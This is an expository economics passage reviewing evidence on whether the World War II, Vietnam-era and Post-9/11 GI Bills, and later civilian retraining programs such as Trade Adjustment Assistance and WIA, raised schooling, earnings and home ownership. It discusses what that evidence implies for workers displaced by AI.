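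Studies of later years suggest that veterans' apparent advantage came from selection. In *The Impact of World War II Army Service on Income and Mobility*, Barrera, Ferrara and colleagues (2025) linked almost nine million Army enlistment records to the 1940 census and to 1969 tax returns, producing a sample of more than three million men. In 1969 the men were 37 to 46 years old, close to their peak earning years. Army veterans had higher incomes than other men of the same race or ethnicity, even after allowing for their circumstances in 1940. But when the researchers compared men just old enough to serve with men just too young, the white, Black and Asian veterans had lower incomes. Hispanic and Native American veterans had slightly higher incomes, though the sample contained fewer than 5,000 Native American men.

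This does not show that Army veterans would have been better off without service and benefits, because the comparison group included veterans of the Navy, the Marines and the Korean War, many of whom had GI Bill benefits of their own. Barrera and colleagues used other data to check how much this mattered and found that their cutoff results for the Army were more negative than the results for all World War II veterans. They also measured total income on the tax return, which for most married couples includes the wife's earnings.

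Collins and Zimran report that Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger found a similar reversal in 1994. In the 1980 census, World War II veterans earned more than nonveterans of about the same age. When Angrist and Krueger used quarter of birth to isolate differences in service that the men had not chosen, the advantage disappeared or turned negative. They concluded that the men who served would have earned more even if they had not served.

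Meschede and colleagues reported a far larger gain, with service and benefits raising white veterans' incomes by an average of $16,000 a year. That would match Collins and Zimran's 3 to 10 percent only for men who earned at least $160,000, so the two results cannot both describe typical veterans. Overall, the evidence is against the larger estimate.

The averages may hide gains among poorer men. A 2017 study by Megan Thomas found that military service and benefits made World War II veterans more likely to have a job in 1970 and to live above the poverty line.

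### Why more schooling did not mean higher pay

Even a large gain for each additional graduate raises average pay only slightly when there are few additional graduates. If service and benefits led 5 more veterans in 100 to finish college, and each earned 40 percent more as a result, the average veteran's pay would rise by only 2 percent. Bound and Turner's preferred estimate is that service and benefits added at most 0.28 years of college per veteran. If each year of schooling raises pay by about 7 percent, as economists often assume, the average gain is again about 2 percent.

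Lost work experience could easily cancel that. *You Can't Handle the Truth* (Barr, Kawano and colleagues, 2021), a study of a much later GI Bill, uses a formula in which *x* years of work raise pay by about 7.3*x* − 0.23*x*² percent. The gain from each further year shrinks, reaching zero after about 16 years. By this formula, a man who missed two years of civilian work would earn about 11 percent less than his peers when he had worked for three years and they had worked for five. The gap would be between 4 and 5 percent once he had worked for ten years, and it would be gone after 15.

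The formula comes from recent data, so it is only a rough guide to the 1940s, but it fits the older veterans well. By 1950 they had gained about 0.2 of a grade of schooling relative to similar nonveterans, worth perhaps 1.5 percent in pay. If they had worked for about ten years and missed two, the formula predicts that they would earn about 3 percent less than those nonveterans, close to what Collins and Zimran found.

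Younger veterans earned more than similar nonveterans, even though missing years of work should have reduced their earnings more because they had less work experience. Military training or preference in hiring may have helped them, or they may have been healthier or more able in ways the census did not record. Collins and Zimran tested how much such unrecorded differences could matter. Under their assumptions, the younger veterans' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

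The 1969 results are puzzling for a different reason. After more than 20 years in the workforce, the years of work veterans had missed should no longer have mattered, and their extra schooling should have left them slightly ahead. War jobs probably drew boys on the early side of the cutoff out of high school, which may explain the results. Those men would have earned less in 1969 whether or not they had served, and their lower pay would wrongly appear in the cutoff comparison as an effect of service.

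World War II veterans also reached the job market too early to gain the most from a degree. The college wage premium, the percentage by which college graduates out-earn high school graduates, rose sharply from the 1980s, according to Althoff and Szerman. By 1985, a man born in 1925 was 60 and near the end of his career. Althoff and Szerman argue that extra schooling did raise white veterans' earnings, but they infer this from the higher pay of more educated men, who may also have differed in ability. For Black veterans, they find almost no return to the vocational training that many received instead.

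### The claim of a sevenfold return

Admirers of the GI Bill often say Congress estimated that the economy got back seven dollars for every dollar spent, a claim that appears in American RadioWorks' *The history of the GI Bill*. The figure goes back to a 1988 cost-benefit analysis by a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, but the ratio appears in a table that the Labor Party, a small American party with union roots, built from that analysis.

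| Item | Billions of 1952 dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of sending veterans to college | 7.0 |
| Extra national output due to extra education | 35.6 |
| Extra federal tax revenue | 12.8 |
| Total benefits | 48.4 |

The ratio is about 5.1 when taxes are counted only once. The 6.90 dollars that people round to seven comes from dividing 48.4 by 7.0, but the 48.4 includes both the extra earnings and the tax paid out of them. When a graduate earns an extra $1,000 and pays $200 of it in tax, the country has gained $1,000, not $1,200.

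The output figure depends on how many students would have gone to college without the law. The subcommittee estimated that about 40 percent would not have gone. That was a reasonable guess, since Bound and Turner's later estimates imply that veterans would not have completed about a third of their benefit-funded college years without the benefits. Using a third instead of 40 percent would lower the extra output to about $30 billion and the ratio to about 4.2.

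The cost estimate is also too low because it leaves out what students would have produced if they had been working. Bound and Turner estimated that the subsistence allowance replaced only about half of a single man's lost wages, so the federal budget did not include much of the cost of his education.

Even a corrected ratio would not be evidence that the GI Bill caused the gain, because the subcommittee had no comparison group of similar men without benefits. Such a calculation depends on an assumed value for extra education, usually based on the pay gap between graduates and other workers. Part of that gap exists because abler and better-connected people are more likely to finish college. If the extra schooling had been worth as much as the table implies, it should have raised veterans' pay, but the direct estimates show little or no gain. The ratio also covers only college, which received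 38 percent of education and training spending, so it does not measure the return on vocational training.

### The Vietnam-era GI Bill

The best evidence that veterans' benefits raised pay comes from the Vietnam era. In *The Effect of Veterans Benefits on Veterans' Education and Earnings* (1993), Angrist tried to separate the effect of benefits from the effect of service. He used each man's schooling when he entered the military to allow for differences between those who later used benefits and those who did not, and he also used differences in when the men served. He found that benefits added about 1.4 years of schooling for each man who used them. Estimated separately from schooling completed before service, each year of schooling after service raised annual earnings by about 4.3 percent. Together, the two estimates imply a gain of about 6 percent in annual earnings.

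Most of the gain went to the 77 percent of users who attended college or graduate school, so the other users' courses did little to raise their pay. Even for the college-goers, each extra year of schooling raised earnings by only 4.3 percent, compared with the usual 7 percent. *The Effect of Veterans Benefits on Education and Earnings*, a summary by IVMF, a veterans' research institute at Syracuse University, notes that the gain may also have been smaller than the earnings men lost by serving.

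In 2011, Angrist and Stacey Chen measured how service in the Vietnam War affected men's schooling and pay. The government drew birth dates at random to decide whom to draft first, so men whose dates were drawn early served more often for reasons unrelated to their ability. Barr and colleagues report that college completion rose by about 5 percentage points and that the extra schooling offset the pay drafted men lost through missed experience. By this evidence, the Vietnam-era GI Bill worked as compensation, the standard that Collins and Zimran apply to the 1944 law.

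For a program without military service, Angrist's 6 percent is the more relevant figure because it measures the effect of the benefits alone. But the veterans in his study who used the benefits were mostly young men who had left school only a few years earlier.

### The Post-9/11 GI Bill

In 2008 Congress passed the Post-9/11 GI Bill, which roughly doubled the maximum benefit, on average, for people who had served after September 10, 2001. The previous program had paid student veterans a flat sum of up to $1,321 a month. From August 2009, the new one paid tuition directly to the college, up to the highest public tuition in the state, and gave veterans who studied at least half-time a housing allowance. The allowance ranged from $630 a month in parts of Oklahoma and Louisiana to $2,512 around San Francisco.

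Barr and colleagues matched Army files to college records and tax returns to compare people who left the Army in 2003 or 2004, too early to gain much from the new law, with people who left in 2008 or 2009, just in time for it. Because the economy also changed between those years, they used veterans with a general discharge as a comparison group. The Army gives this discharge for problems such as repeated lateness, drug use or poor fitness. The law did not affect these veterans because they cannot use the GI Bill, though they keep other benefits.

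If average pay nine years after leaving the Army fell by $500 between the earlier and later groups of eligible veterans but rose by $400 among ineligible ones, the estimated effect would be a loss of $900 (−500 − 400). This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law, average pay would have changed by the same amount for eligible and ineligible veterans.

The actual results for eligible veterans, compared with ineligible ones, were:

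| Outcome | Effect of the new law |
|---|---|
| Benefits received | +$7,100 |
| Time in college, measured by benefits used | +0.17 academic years |
| Bachelor's degree within six years | +1.2 points, from a base of 9% |
| Associate's degree within three years | +0.4 points |
| Annual earnings six years after leaving | −$3,000 |
| Annual earnings nine years after leaving | −$900, from a base of $32,000 |

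The law cost over $590,000 for each additional bachelor's degree ($7,100 ÷ 0.012), though much of that money was income for veterans who would have enrolled anyway.

The newer law looks less effective than it should when Barr and colleagues contrast their small gain in schooling with the one to two years that Angrist found for Vietnam-era veterans. Angrist measured the gain per user, while their figure averages over every eligible veteran, including those who never enrolled. They also measured the effect of expanding an already generous program, whose earlier benefits had probably already drawn in the veterans with the most to gain from college.

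The loss in earnings is the more surprising result, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Six years after the first group left the Army, jobs were scarce because of the 2008 financial crisis. If the slump hurt ineligible veterans most, their later recovery would make eligible veterans seem to fall behind. Barr and colleagues controlled for local unemployment and incomes, and the estimates barely changed. When they measured earnings in percentage terms, however, the loss was statistically significant only in the sixth year.

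### The type of school and the time out of work

The new money mainly changed where veterans studied. Within two years of leaving the Army, about as many eligible veterans had enrolled as before, but the share at for-profit colleges rose by 1.5 percentage points and the share at four-year public colleges fell by 1.6. As under the 1944 law, the government paid the school, so a veteran had little financial reason to avoid a low-quality one.

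Barr and colleagues also studied veterans who had chosen a college before Congress passed the law. The new money could keep these students enrolled longer but could not have influenced which school they first chose.

| First college | Change in bachelor's degrees | Earnings nine years after enrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year public | +7 points | Higher |
| Community college | +3 points | Higher |
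| Four-year private | Too few students to tell | Too few students to tell |
| For-profit | No increase | No gain, possibly a loss |

The share of veterans at for-profit colleges who earned an associate's degree rose by 6.8 percentage points, but their pay did not rise. A program that judged these colleges by the number of qualifications they awarded would have counted them as a success.

When Barr and colleagues split the overall fall in pay into parts, missed work experience explained more than 100% of it, and the move away from public colleges explained a smaller share. They conclude, however, that missed experience cannot fully explain the loss, because veterans studied for only a short time and the loss remained after adjusting for experience. A rough check supports this conclusion. By their formula, missing 0.17 to 0.2 years of work would cost someone who earns $32,000 at most about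 $400 to $470 a year, roughly half of the $900 loss. Weak courses probably account for much of the rest, and some veterans may have spent longer out of work than the college records show.

Barr and colleagues also projected earnings over 30 years and estimated an average loss of $38,800 per veteran in present value, which counts later earnings for less. Even if each extra year of school raised pay by 25 percent, far more than most economists think likely, the loss would be $17,500, still more than the $7,100 in extra benefits. These projections may be too pessimistic because they start from earnings in the seventh year, and the earnings gap was still closing two years later.

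The losses were largest among veterans with the fewest marketable skills. Those who had held jobs such as infantryman or cook, or had scored below the median on the military's aptitude test, were the most likely to move to for-profit colleges. Nine years later, they earned $1,600 to $1,700 less than they otherwise would have. Veterans with skilled military jobs, such as programmers and intelligence analysts, did not change their college choices and may have earned more, though that gain could be due to chance.

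Barr and colleagues think the first group may be a guide to retraining civilians whose skills have become obsolete. Workers displaced from cognitive work don't fit neatly into either group. A laid-off programmer has the education of the skilled veterans but, like the infantryman, may have experience that employers don't want. She is also likely to be older than these veterans, who left the Army at 24 on average, so she would have less time to catch up.

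More recent work has focused on the quality of schools. A federal project has linked the student records and tax-record earnings of all enlisted veterans covered by the Post-9/11 GI Bill. *New Report Analyzes GI Bill Lessons for Higher Education Oversight* (2025), from the advocacy group Veterans Education Success, draws on that work to argue that without strong oversight, low-quality and predatory schools receive too much GI Bill money. This agrees with Barr and colleagues' findings on for-profit colleges. But veterans who choose different schools also differ in preparation, so linked records alone cannot show how much of the gap in their pay the schools caused.

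### Home ownership

People most often credit the GI Bill's home loans with building the postwar middle class. The government guaranteed these loans, so if a veteran borrowed $8,000 and stopped paying, and the house then sold for $5,000, the government would cover the lender's $3,000 loss. Lenders with that protection did not need a large down payment, so veterans could buy a house before they had saved for one. Althoff and Szerman, citing the economist Daniel Fetter, report that more than 60 percent of the veterans who bought homes through the program could not otherwise have afforded the down payment.

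In 2013, Fetter used a cutoff comparison to test whether the GI Bill's home loans increased home ownership. As Collins and Zimran report, men with access to the loans were more likely to own a home in 1960, but not in 1970 or 1980. Althoff and Szerman also find no lasting effect on home ownership.

The two findings are compatible if the loans, on average, moved purchases forward by some years but did not turn lifelong renters into owners. A man born in 1927 was 33 in 1960 and 43 in 1970. With the loan guarantee, he could have bought a house at 30, while without it he might have rented while he saved and bought at 38. The two cases would differ in the 1960 census but not in the 1970 census.

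Buying earlier still had value. A man who bought at 30 instead of 38 had eight more years to pay off his loan, at a legally capped interest rate, and gained from any rise in house prices over that time. Fetter's result comes from the youngest veterans, though. Many of the men they were compared with, who were just too young for World War II, could use similar loans after serving in Korea, which would make the lasting effect look smaller than it was.

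Many veterans bought homes without a VA loan. In the 1979 survey of veterans that Collins and Zimran tabulate, among those who had ever bought a home, 44 percent of white veterans and 43 percent of Black veterans had used one. But 89 percent of white veterans had bought a home by then, compared with 66 percent of Black veterans. The racial gap was therefore in who bought a home at all, and those who never did would include any veterans whom lenders had turned away.

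## Whether the GI Bill's success depended on postwar demand

Veterans came home to a labor shortage, and several economists and historians credit that shortage, more than the GI Bill, for how well the veterans did. The argument is that veterans would have found work without the Act, that their training paid off only because the number of skilled jobs was growing, and that the same subsidy would have returned less if jobs had been scarce. The evidence is strong for the first claim, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

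### The labor market from 1945 to 1950

Government purchases were almost half of US output at the peak of the war, and they fell by 70 percent within a year of its end, according to Fujita and colleagues. Total output fell by 24 percent. A loss that large would normally raise unemployment by about 12 percentage points, but unemployment rose by only about three. The rate went from 1 percent in the first half of 1945 to a peak of 4.2 percent in the spring of 1946. It then stayed just below 4 percent until the recession of 1949, when it reached almost 8 percent.

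Unemployment rose little after the war partly because the labor force, which counts everyone working or looking for work, shrank by 10 percent between early 1945 and early 1946. Changes in working hours and in output per worker mattered almost as much. In a 1951 survey of work histories in a few cities, most people who had lost a civilian job and stayed in the labor force had gone straight into another one. The survey covered only people who had worked in 1950, so it missed anyone who lost a wartime job and never found another.

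Many of those who left the labor force were women. Moser reports that women's share of the workforce rose from 28 percent in 1940 to 37 percent during the war and fell to 32 percent afterward. Job losses were concentrated in war plants. Of the women who worked in aircraft, ordnance and shipbuilding in the spring of 1945, only 34 percent had a job the following winter, compared with 74 percent of the men. In other manufacturing, more than 90 percent of both women and men still had a job.

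Economists disagree about whether the women who left work after the war did so by choice. This bears on the GI Bill because a veteran who took over a woman's job did not need the economy to create a new one. *Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation During World War II* concludes that returning veterans and cutbacks in war industries displaced many women who wanted to keep working. Fujita and colleagues think that most left for family reasons. They cite a 1951 census survey of women who had worked during the war but not afterward. In it, 68 percent gave family responsibilities or their family's wishes as the reason, and only 4 percent said that they had been laid off or couldn't find suitable work. But the women answered about five years later, and someone who lost a shipyard job and then had a child could truthfully have given either reason.

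Private spending replaced the lost military orders. Interest rates were low, and families had saved money during the war, when there was little to buy. In Fujita and colleagues' model, the wartime backlog of investment was enough to cause the boom even without the savings or low rates.

### Whether veterans would have found work without the Act

Many veterans struggled to find work at first. By January 1946, 8.6 million were in civilian life, up from 2.5 million when the war ended in August 1945. Only 75 percent were working or looking for work, and about 14 percent of that group, or roughly 900,000, were unemployed. By the end of 1946 the number of veterans had grown to about 13 million, but their unemployment rate had fallen to 6 or 7 percent.

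Employers hired millions of men within a year, and most of the GI Bill did nothing to create jobs for them. Tuition payments and unemployment benefits support people who are not working. On-the-job training may be an exception, because the government paid trainees an allowance that let employers hire them at lower wages. About two million veterans trained this way, and some of their jobs might not have existed without the allowance.

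The readjustment allowance gave veterans time to look for work, and most seem to have drawn it for only a few months. Eden's spending estimates average about $196 per veteran. Since 58 percent of veterans drew the allowance, that is about $340 per recipient, or 17 weeks at $20 a week. Her figures are in 1944 dollars, and prices rose afterward, so the true average was probably nearer 20 weeks, against a limit of 52. Some veterans rested for part of that time instead of looking for work, and some payments went to self-employed men with low earnings.

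The GI Bill also kept some men out of the job market by sending them to school. A rough estimate of this effect for the fall of 1946, when veterans' enrollment surged, takes four steps.

1. Almost 9 percent of veterans were in school, or about 1.1 million people.
2. Some students also worked or looked for work. Among all men aged 20 to 24 that October, 22 percent were in school, and 18 percent were in school and out of the labor force. If the same ratio held for veterans of all ages, about 900,000 of them were out of the labor force because they were studying.
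3. Some of them would have been studying in any case. In April 1940, 7 percent of men aged 20 to 24 were in school and out of the labor force, so 11 of the 18 points were new. That share of 900,000 is 550,000.
4. Even those 550,000 include men who were finishing an education that the war had interrupted and who might have gone back without help. Bound and Turner's results imply that the law and military service added only about a third of the college years that veterans completed on benefits. A third of 900,000 is 300,000.

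Moser calculated that 800,000 additional job seekers would have raised unemployment by 1.4 percentage points if none of them had found work. On the same basis, 300,000 to 550,000 would have raised it by 0.5 to 1 point, and the full 900,000 by about 1.6 points. Unemployment would have been at most about 5.5 percent, far below the rates of the 1930s. School also only delayed many men's search for work. A veteran who started a four-year degree in 1946 graduated in 1950, just after the recession.

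GI Bill spending was too small to explain the postwar boom. Althoff and Szerman put the total at $22.5 billion. Even if the government had spent half of that between 1946 and 1948, it would have averaged less than $4 billion a year, compared with $33 billion of private investment in 1946.

The home loans may have mattered more. By 1955 lenders had made about $33 billion in guaranteed loans. If the guarantees let many veterans buy houses years earlier, builders would have put up some of those houses earlier too. Some of the postwar demand that critics credit for veterans' success may therefore have come from the GI Bill itself, although many of these borrowers could have gotten loans without a guarantee.

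### What a degree was worth

How much a degree raised a veteran's pay depended on the college wage premium, the extra amount employers pay college graduates. *The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007) estimates this premium from 1915 to 2005, and *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) continues the series to 2017. Both report the premium in logarithms, which the table converts into percentages.

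| Year | College wage premium |
|---|---|
| 1915 (based on Iowa) | 89% |
| 1940 | 65% |
| 1950 | 37% |
| 1960 | 49% |
| 1970 | 59% |
| 1980 | 48% |
| 1990 | 72% |
| 2005 | 86% |
| 2017 | 96% |

The wage premium for education fell more in the 1940s than in any other decade on record. Goldin and Margo (1992) found in *The Great Compression* that pay gaps of all kinds narrowed in those years. In 1940, a man at the 90th percentile of pay earned 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th, but by 1950 the ratio had fallen to 2.9. They attribute some of the change to the National War Labor Board, which controlled wages during the war, and much of the rest to rising demand for unskilled labor at a time when the number of educated workers was growing.

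Goldin and Katz estimate that the college wage premium was about 37 percent in 1949, and that it would have been about 57 percent without strong unions, the lingering effects of wartime wage controls and other temporary conditions.

Goldin and Katz calculate that demand for college-educated workers, relative to everyone else, fell by about 0.7 percent a year in the 1940s, so growth in skilled jobs does not explain why training paid off in that decade. The wage advantage of high school graduates also shrank. In 1940 they earned 41 percent more than workers who had stopped at eighth grade, and in 1950 only 24 percent more. The decline affected veterans who had used their benefits to finish high school.

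The claim is more accurate for the 1950s, when relative demand for college-educated workers grew by about 4.3 percent a year, than for 1940 to 1960 as a whole. Over those two decades, relative supply grew by 2.6 percent a year and demand by 1.8 percent, so the college wage premium fell from 65 to 49 percent. The estimates imply that with the same growth in supply and no growth in demand, the premium would have fallen to about 19 percent. Most of the premium a veteran earned for a degree in 1960 therefore depended on growth in employers' demand for graduates since 1940.

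The timing also helps explain why studies of veterans' pay find such small gains. Collins and Zimran measured earnings when the college wage premium was at its lowest. The premium stayed below its 1940 level for most of the veterans' careers, so today's premium of about 96 percent greatly overstates what a GI Bill graduate could have expected.

High demand for graduates was not enough by itself to send veterans to college. After the First World War, graduates still earned a high wage premium, but veterans received no education benefits. Althoff and Szerman find no clear effect of service in that war on schooling at any level, though a small effect would be hard to detect.

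Growing demand also did not help men whom employers refused to hire. Black veterans looked for work during the same boom, but training did much less for their pay than for white veterans' pay. Few of the Black carpenters the Army had trained could get work as carpenters, even though a housing backlog kept builders busy. Poor courses explain some of the low returns to Black veterans' training, but they can't explain why so few of these carpenters found work in their trade.

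### Whether the new graduates created skilled jobs

Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, argues that the supply of graduates can itself create demand for them. The GI Bill may therefore have affected how fast demand for graduates grew, which this account has so far assumed it did not. Suppose a company can spend $1 million designing an office machine that only graduates can use, and expects to earn $50 a year for each graduate who uses it. With 10,000 graduates, it recovers its money in two years. With 20,000, it does so in one. More graduates make it more profitable to invent tools for graduates, and those tools make graduates more productive.

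An increase in graduates would at first lower their pay premium, because they compete with one another for the existing jobs. The premium would later recover as companies invent new technology for them to use. If this second effect is strong enough, the premium would end up higher than before the increase.

Acemoglu (1997), in an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of American high schools. The graduation rate doubled in the 1910s, and high school graduates' pay advantage dropped sharply. In the 1920s the number of graduates grew even faster, but their pay advantage began to rise slightly. New office equipment and new industries such as chemicals and electrical machinery had probably increased demand for them.

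The college wage premium fell in the 1940s and recovered in the 1950s and 1960s. If the GI Bill's graduates caused the recovery, the law created some of the demand that critics say it depended on. Althoff and Szerman take a version of this view, writing that the law helped lay the foundation of the postwar knowledge economy.

Two facts count against it. First, the supply of college-educated workers relative to other workers did not grow unusually fast. It grew by 2.4 percent a year in the 1940s and 2.9 percent in the 1950s, compared with 3.2 percent a year between 1915 and 1940. Growth might have been slower still without the GI Bill, because the war had kept so many young men out of college. But companies deciding what to invent would have seen no sudden surge of graduates. The surge came in the 1970s, when relative supply grew by 5 percent a year, and Acemoglu uses that surge to explain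 the rise in the college wage premium during the 1980s.

The recovery of the college wage premium also has a simpler explanation. If temporary wartime conditions had pushed it down, it would have risen as they faded, even without new technology for graduates. By 1970 it was still below its 1940 level, so the postwar decades don't support the stronger version of Acemoglu's theory, in which extra graduates eventually raise the premium above its starting point.

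Economists also disagree about the rise in the premium after 1980. Autor and colleagues compared the four decades before 1979 with the four after. They attribute 62 percent of the difference in the premium's growth to slower growth in the supply of graduates and 38 percent to faster growth in demand. However, their method assumes that demand grows along a steady trend regardless of supply. If Acemoglu is right, part of that trend was a response to earlier increases in the number of graduates, and the method cannot identify that part.

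### The same subsidy in a weaker economy

A slack economy may reduce the value of training, but it also reduces the cost, because trainees give up less in wages. Suppose a man can earn $2,400 a year when he has work, and a two-year course would raise his pay by $300 a year for the next 30 years. In a weak job market, he would find work only half the time. The table leaves out tuition and allowances.

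| Job market | Wages given up while studying | Extra pay over 30 years | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | $4,800 | $9,000 | $4,200 |
| Weak while he studies, strong afterward | $2,400 | $9,000 | $6,600 |
| Weak throughout | $2,400 | $4,500 | $2,100 |

Training during a temporary slump can therefore be a better investment than training during a boom, but it becomes a worse one if demand stays weak. Lasting weakness is the greater danger for people whose kind of work AI has permanently reduced.

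The 1949 recession provides one small test. Collins and Zimran studied earnings from that year, because the 1950 census asked about income in the previous year. Younger white veterans still earned slightly more than similar nonveterans. Their advantage did not depend on full employment that year, although veterans were more likely to work for the government, where jobs are usually safer in a recession. A short recession after three years of boom is also very different from a decade of high unemployment.

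Canada provides a test outside the United States. Its Veterans Charter offered university education, vocational training, land grants and business loans, and required the federal civil service to hire veterans first, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Veterans and the Second World War*. Almost 35,000 veterans were at university by February 1947. Legion Magazine's *Schooling soldiers* puts the total who attended at 54,000.

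*Education, Earnings, and the "Canadian G.I. Bill"* (Lemieux and Card, 1998) also estimated how this schooling affected men's pay. It used the 1971 and 1981 censuses to compare changes in schooling and earnings across birth cohorts of English-speaking men in Ontario and French-speaking men in Quebec, fewer of whom had served. As a hypothetical example, if war-age men in Ontario gained 0.4 years of schooling and 4 percent in pay relative to what the Quebec pattern would predict, each year of schooling would have raised pay by about 10 percent.

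One study found that each year of schooling that came from the program raised pay by at least as much as ordinary comparisons between more and less educated men would suggest. A second method gave the same result, on the assumption that the benefits had changed the plans of veterans from poorer families more than those of veterans from richer ones.

The comparison of Ontario and Quebec is more favorable to the GI Bill model than most of the American evidence on pay. It suggests that men who studied because the government paid gained at least as much from it as men who would have studied anyway. The gains were still there 25 to 35 years after the war. But because the men gained less than half a year of schooling on average, their average pay would have risen by only a few percent. Canada also prospered after the war, so the comparison can't show what the program would have achieved in a depression.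 It could also mislead if Ontario and Quebec were changing in different ways for other reasons, such as school reforms.

Later American GI Bills operated in weaker job markets, and their results do not follow the economy closely. Vietnam-era veterans went to college in large numbers in the 1970s, when growth was slowing and the college wage premium was falling, yet the benefits raised users' pay by about 6 percent. Veterans who left the Army in 2008 and 2009 faced a severe slump, though the premium was close to its highest level in a century. Their more generous benefits appear to have lowered their pay, partly because some of them chose worse schools. Differences in the schools, the students and the size of the subsidy may matter as much as the job market, and there are too few programs to separate these influences. None of these programs operated in an economy where unemployment stayed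 as high as it was in the 1930s.

### The effect on the whole economy

No study has measured the GI Bill's effect on the whole economy. Collins and Zimran note that this would require modeling how the entire economy would have developed without the law, and they leave that to future research.

Comparing men born in different years can't answer the question, because those men lived in the same economy. Suppose the GI Bill raised a typical veteran's pay from $3,000 to $3,200 by giving him more schooling. Suppose also that better-educated workers made companies more productive, which raised everyone's pay by $100. A researcher would find veterans earning $3,300 and nonveterans $3,100, and would report a gain of $200, missing the $100 that both groups received.

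The hidden effect could also be a loss for some people. Goldin and Katz estimate that when the number of college-educated workers rises by 10 percent relative to others, their relative pay falls by about 6 percent. If the GI Bill increased the number of graduates, it would have reduced the pay of people who graduated without its help and narrowed the pay gap between them and workers with no degree. Comparisons between veterans and nonveterans would largely miss this.

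Comparing places instead of people helps a little. Althoff and Szerman used differences in how more than 6,000 local draft boards applied national rules, which led some counties to send more men to war than others with similar populations. In counties with more veterans, white men's sons later lived in slightly better-educated neighborhoods, even after allowing for whether their own fathers had served. Black men's sons saw no consistent gain. But a comparison between counties still misses anything that affected all of them at once, such as a new technology, a national company's decision to hire more graduates or a change in interest rates. Many graduates also took their skills away from the counties that had drafted them.

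## What retraining has done for workers who lost their jobs

Programs for laid-off civilians are more relevant than any GI Bill to what training could do for people displaced by AI, because most veterans who used their benefits were young and few had lost a career. Some civilian programs raised pay for years, while others had no detectable effect.

### Why displaced workers lose pay for so long

Displaced workers usually lose more from lower pay in their next job than from the months without work. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan give two reasons in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* Much of what people learn at work, such as how the company's systems run and whom to ask, is useful only to that employer. Many companies also promote their own staff into senior jobs, so someone with 15 years' experience elsewhere may have to start near the bottom.

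Earnings losses grow with time in the lost job. Among workers in Washington State who claimed unemployment insurance in 1991, those with less than three years in their old job were earning about 10 percent less four years after losing it, compared with 23 percent less for those with three to six years and about 30 percent less for those with more than six years. Surveys suggest that white-collar workers lose about half as much as blue-collar workers. But losses are larger when a worker's whole industry is shrinking, and AI could shrink several kinds of office work at once.

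The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned 15 to 20 percent less two decades later.

Older workers gain less from retraining because they have fewer years left to earn the higher pay. Jacobson and colleagues consider a $10,000 course that raises pay by $2,000 a year. They calculate that it is worth $40,000, after costs, to a 30-year-old who will work for another 35 years, but $15,700 to a 50-year-old who will work for another 15. The older worker would need a raise of $3,900 a year to gain as much as the younger one. Older workers may also have children to support while they study.

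Fully restoring a worker's lost pay is expensive at any age. At the 7 percent return that economists usually find for schooling, restoring $5,000 a year takes an investment of just over $70,000. That might mean 20 months of study, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in lost wages. A program that spends $3,000 per person should raise pay by only 2 or 3 percent, though that could still be good value.

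### Community college after a layoff

Jacobson and colleagues also followed 65,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994. About 15 percent completed at least one community college course, and these students averaged 0.6 of an academic year. The researchers compared them with displaced workers who did not enroll, adjusting for differences such as earlier pay. A full year of courses raised later earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. The average male student, with 0.6 of a year, would have gained about 5 percent, far less than a long-serving worker typically loses in earnings after a layoff.

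A year of more quantitative courses raised pay by 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while other courses had little effect. Yet about half of men's credits and nearly two-thirds of women's were in the less quantitative subjects.

*The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (2005) reports that older students gained about as much per year of study as younger ones. But older displaced workers were less likely to enroll, as older veterans were under the 1944 GI Bill. Compared with similar men aged 55 to 60, men in their early twenties were 23 percentage points more likely to enroll, while men in their late thirties were only 6 points more likely.

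These students chose to enroll, probably because they expected to benefit, so a larger program might draw in people who would gain less. It is also unclear how much income they gave up to study. Displaced workers who were in school full time earned 60 to 75 percent less than similar workers who were not, but some of them may have enrolled because they could not find work. For a man over 35, the return to society on a year of college was 3.9 percent a year if studying caused the whole difference in earnings, and 10.8 percent if it caused none of it.

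### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the American program for displaced workers that most resembles the GI Bill. It serves people who lose jobs to imports or offshoring, paying for up to three years of training and extending their unemployment insurance while they train. Between 2001 and 2016, the median recipient got $7,500 a year for training and about $15,000 a year to live on.

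*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) measured the effect of Trade Adjustment Assistance by comparing laid-off workers whose cases went to different Department of Labor investigators. Each group of workers is assigned one investigator, and some investigators approve more cases than others. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70 percent of cases and a strict one 50 percent. If workers from otherwise similar plants earn $10,000 more over ten years when their case goes to the lenient investigator, the extra 20 approvals per 100 workers must explain the gap. Approval is then worth $50,000 per worker (10,000 ÷ 0.2).

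Hyman estimates, from data on about 300,000 workers, that retraining raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but afterward they were more likely to have a job and earned higher wages. The yearly gain then shrank to nothing by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspects that the skills learned in short courses went out of date. He also finds that the lasting gains came from the training, not the income support, though some workers might not have trained without that support.

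Hyman estimates the return at between 0 and 9.1 percent a year after counting training, income support and lost wages, and thinks the true figure may be higher. His sample consists mainly of workers from stand-alone rural factories who earned less than $50,000 a year, so his results are weak evidence of how office workers would do.

### The randomized trial of federal training

The main federal training program offers much shorter courses. Congress created it under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 and replaced that law in 2014 with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes a trial in 28 randomly chosen areas, where local staff randomly assigned about 35,000 job seekers to three groups between 2011 and 2013.

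| What the program offered | Share who trained within 30 months, with any funding |
|---|---|
| Basic job-search services, staff help and training | 50% |
| Basic job-search services and staff help | 41% |
| Basic job-search services only | 34% |

Offering training produced no detectable gain in employment or earnings over 30 months. But the trial was a weak test of training, because many people in the other two groups found courses elsewhere. Out of every 100 people, only nine more trained in the first group than in the second. Even if training had raised the pay of those nine by 10 percent, the group's average pay would have risen by less than 1 percent. Mathematica calls the evidence on training inconclusive.

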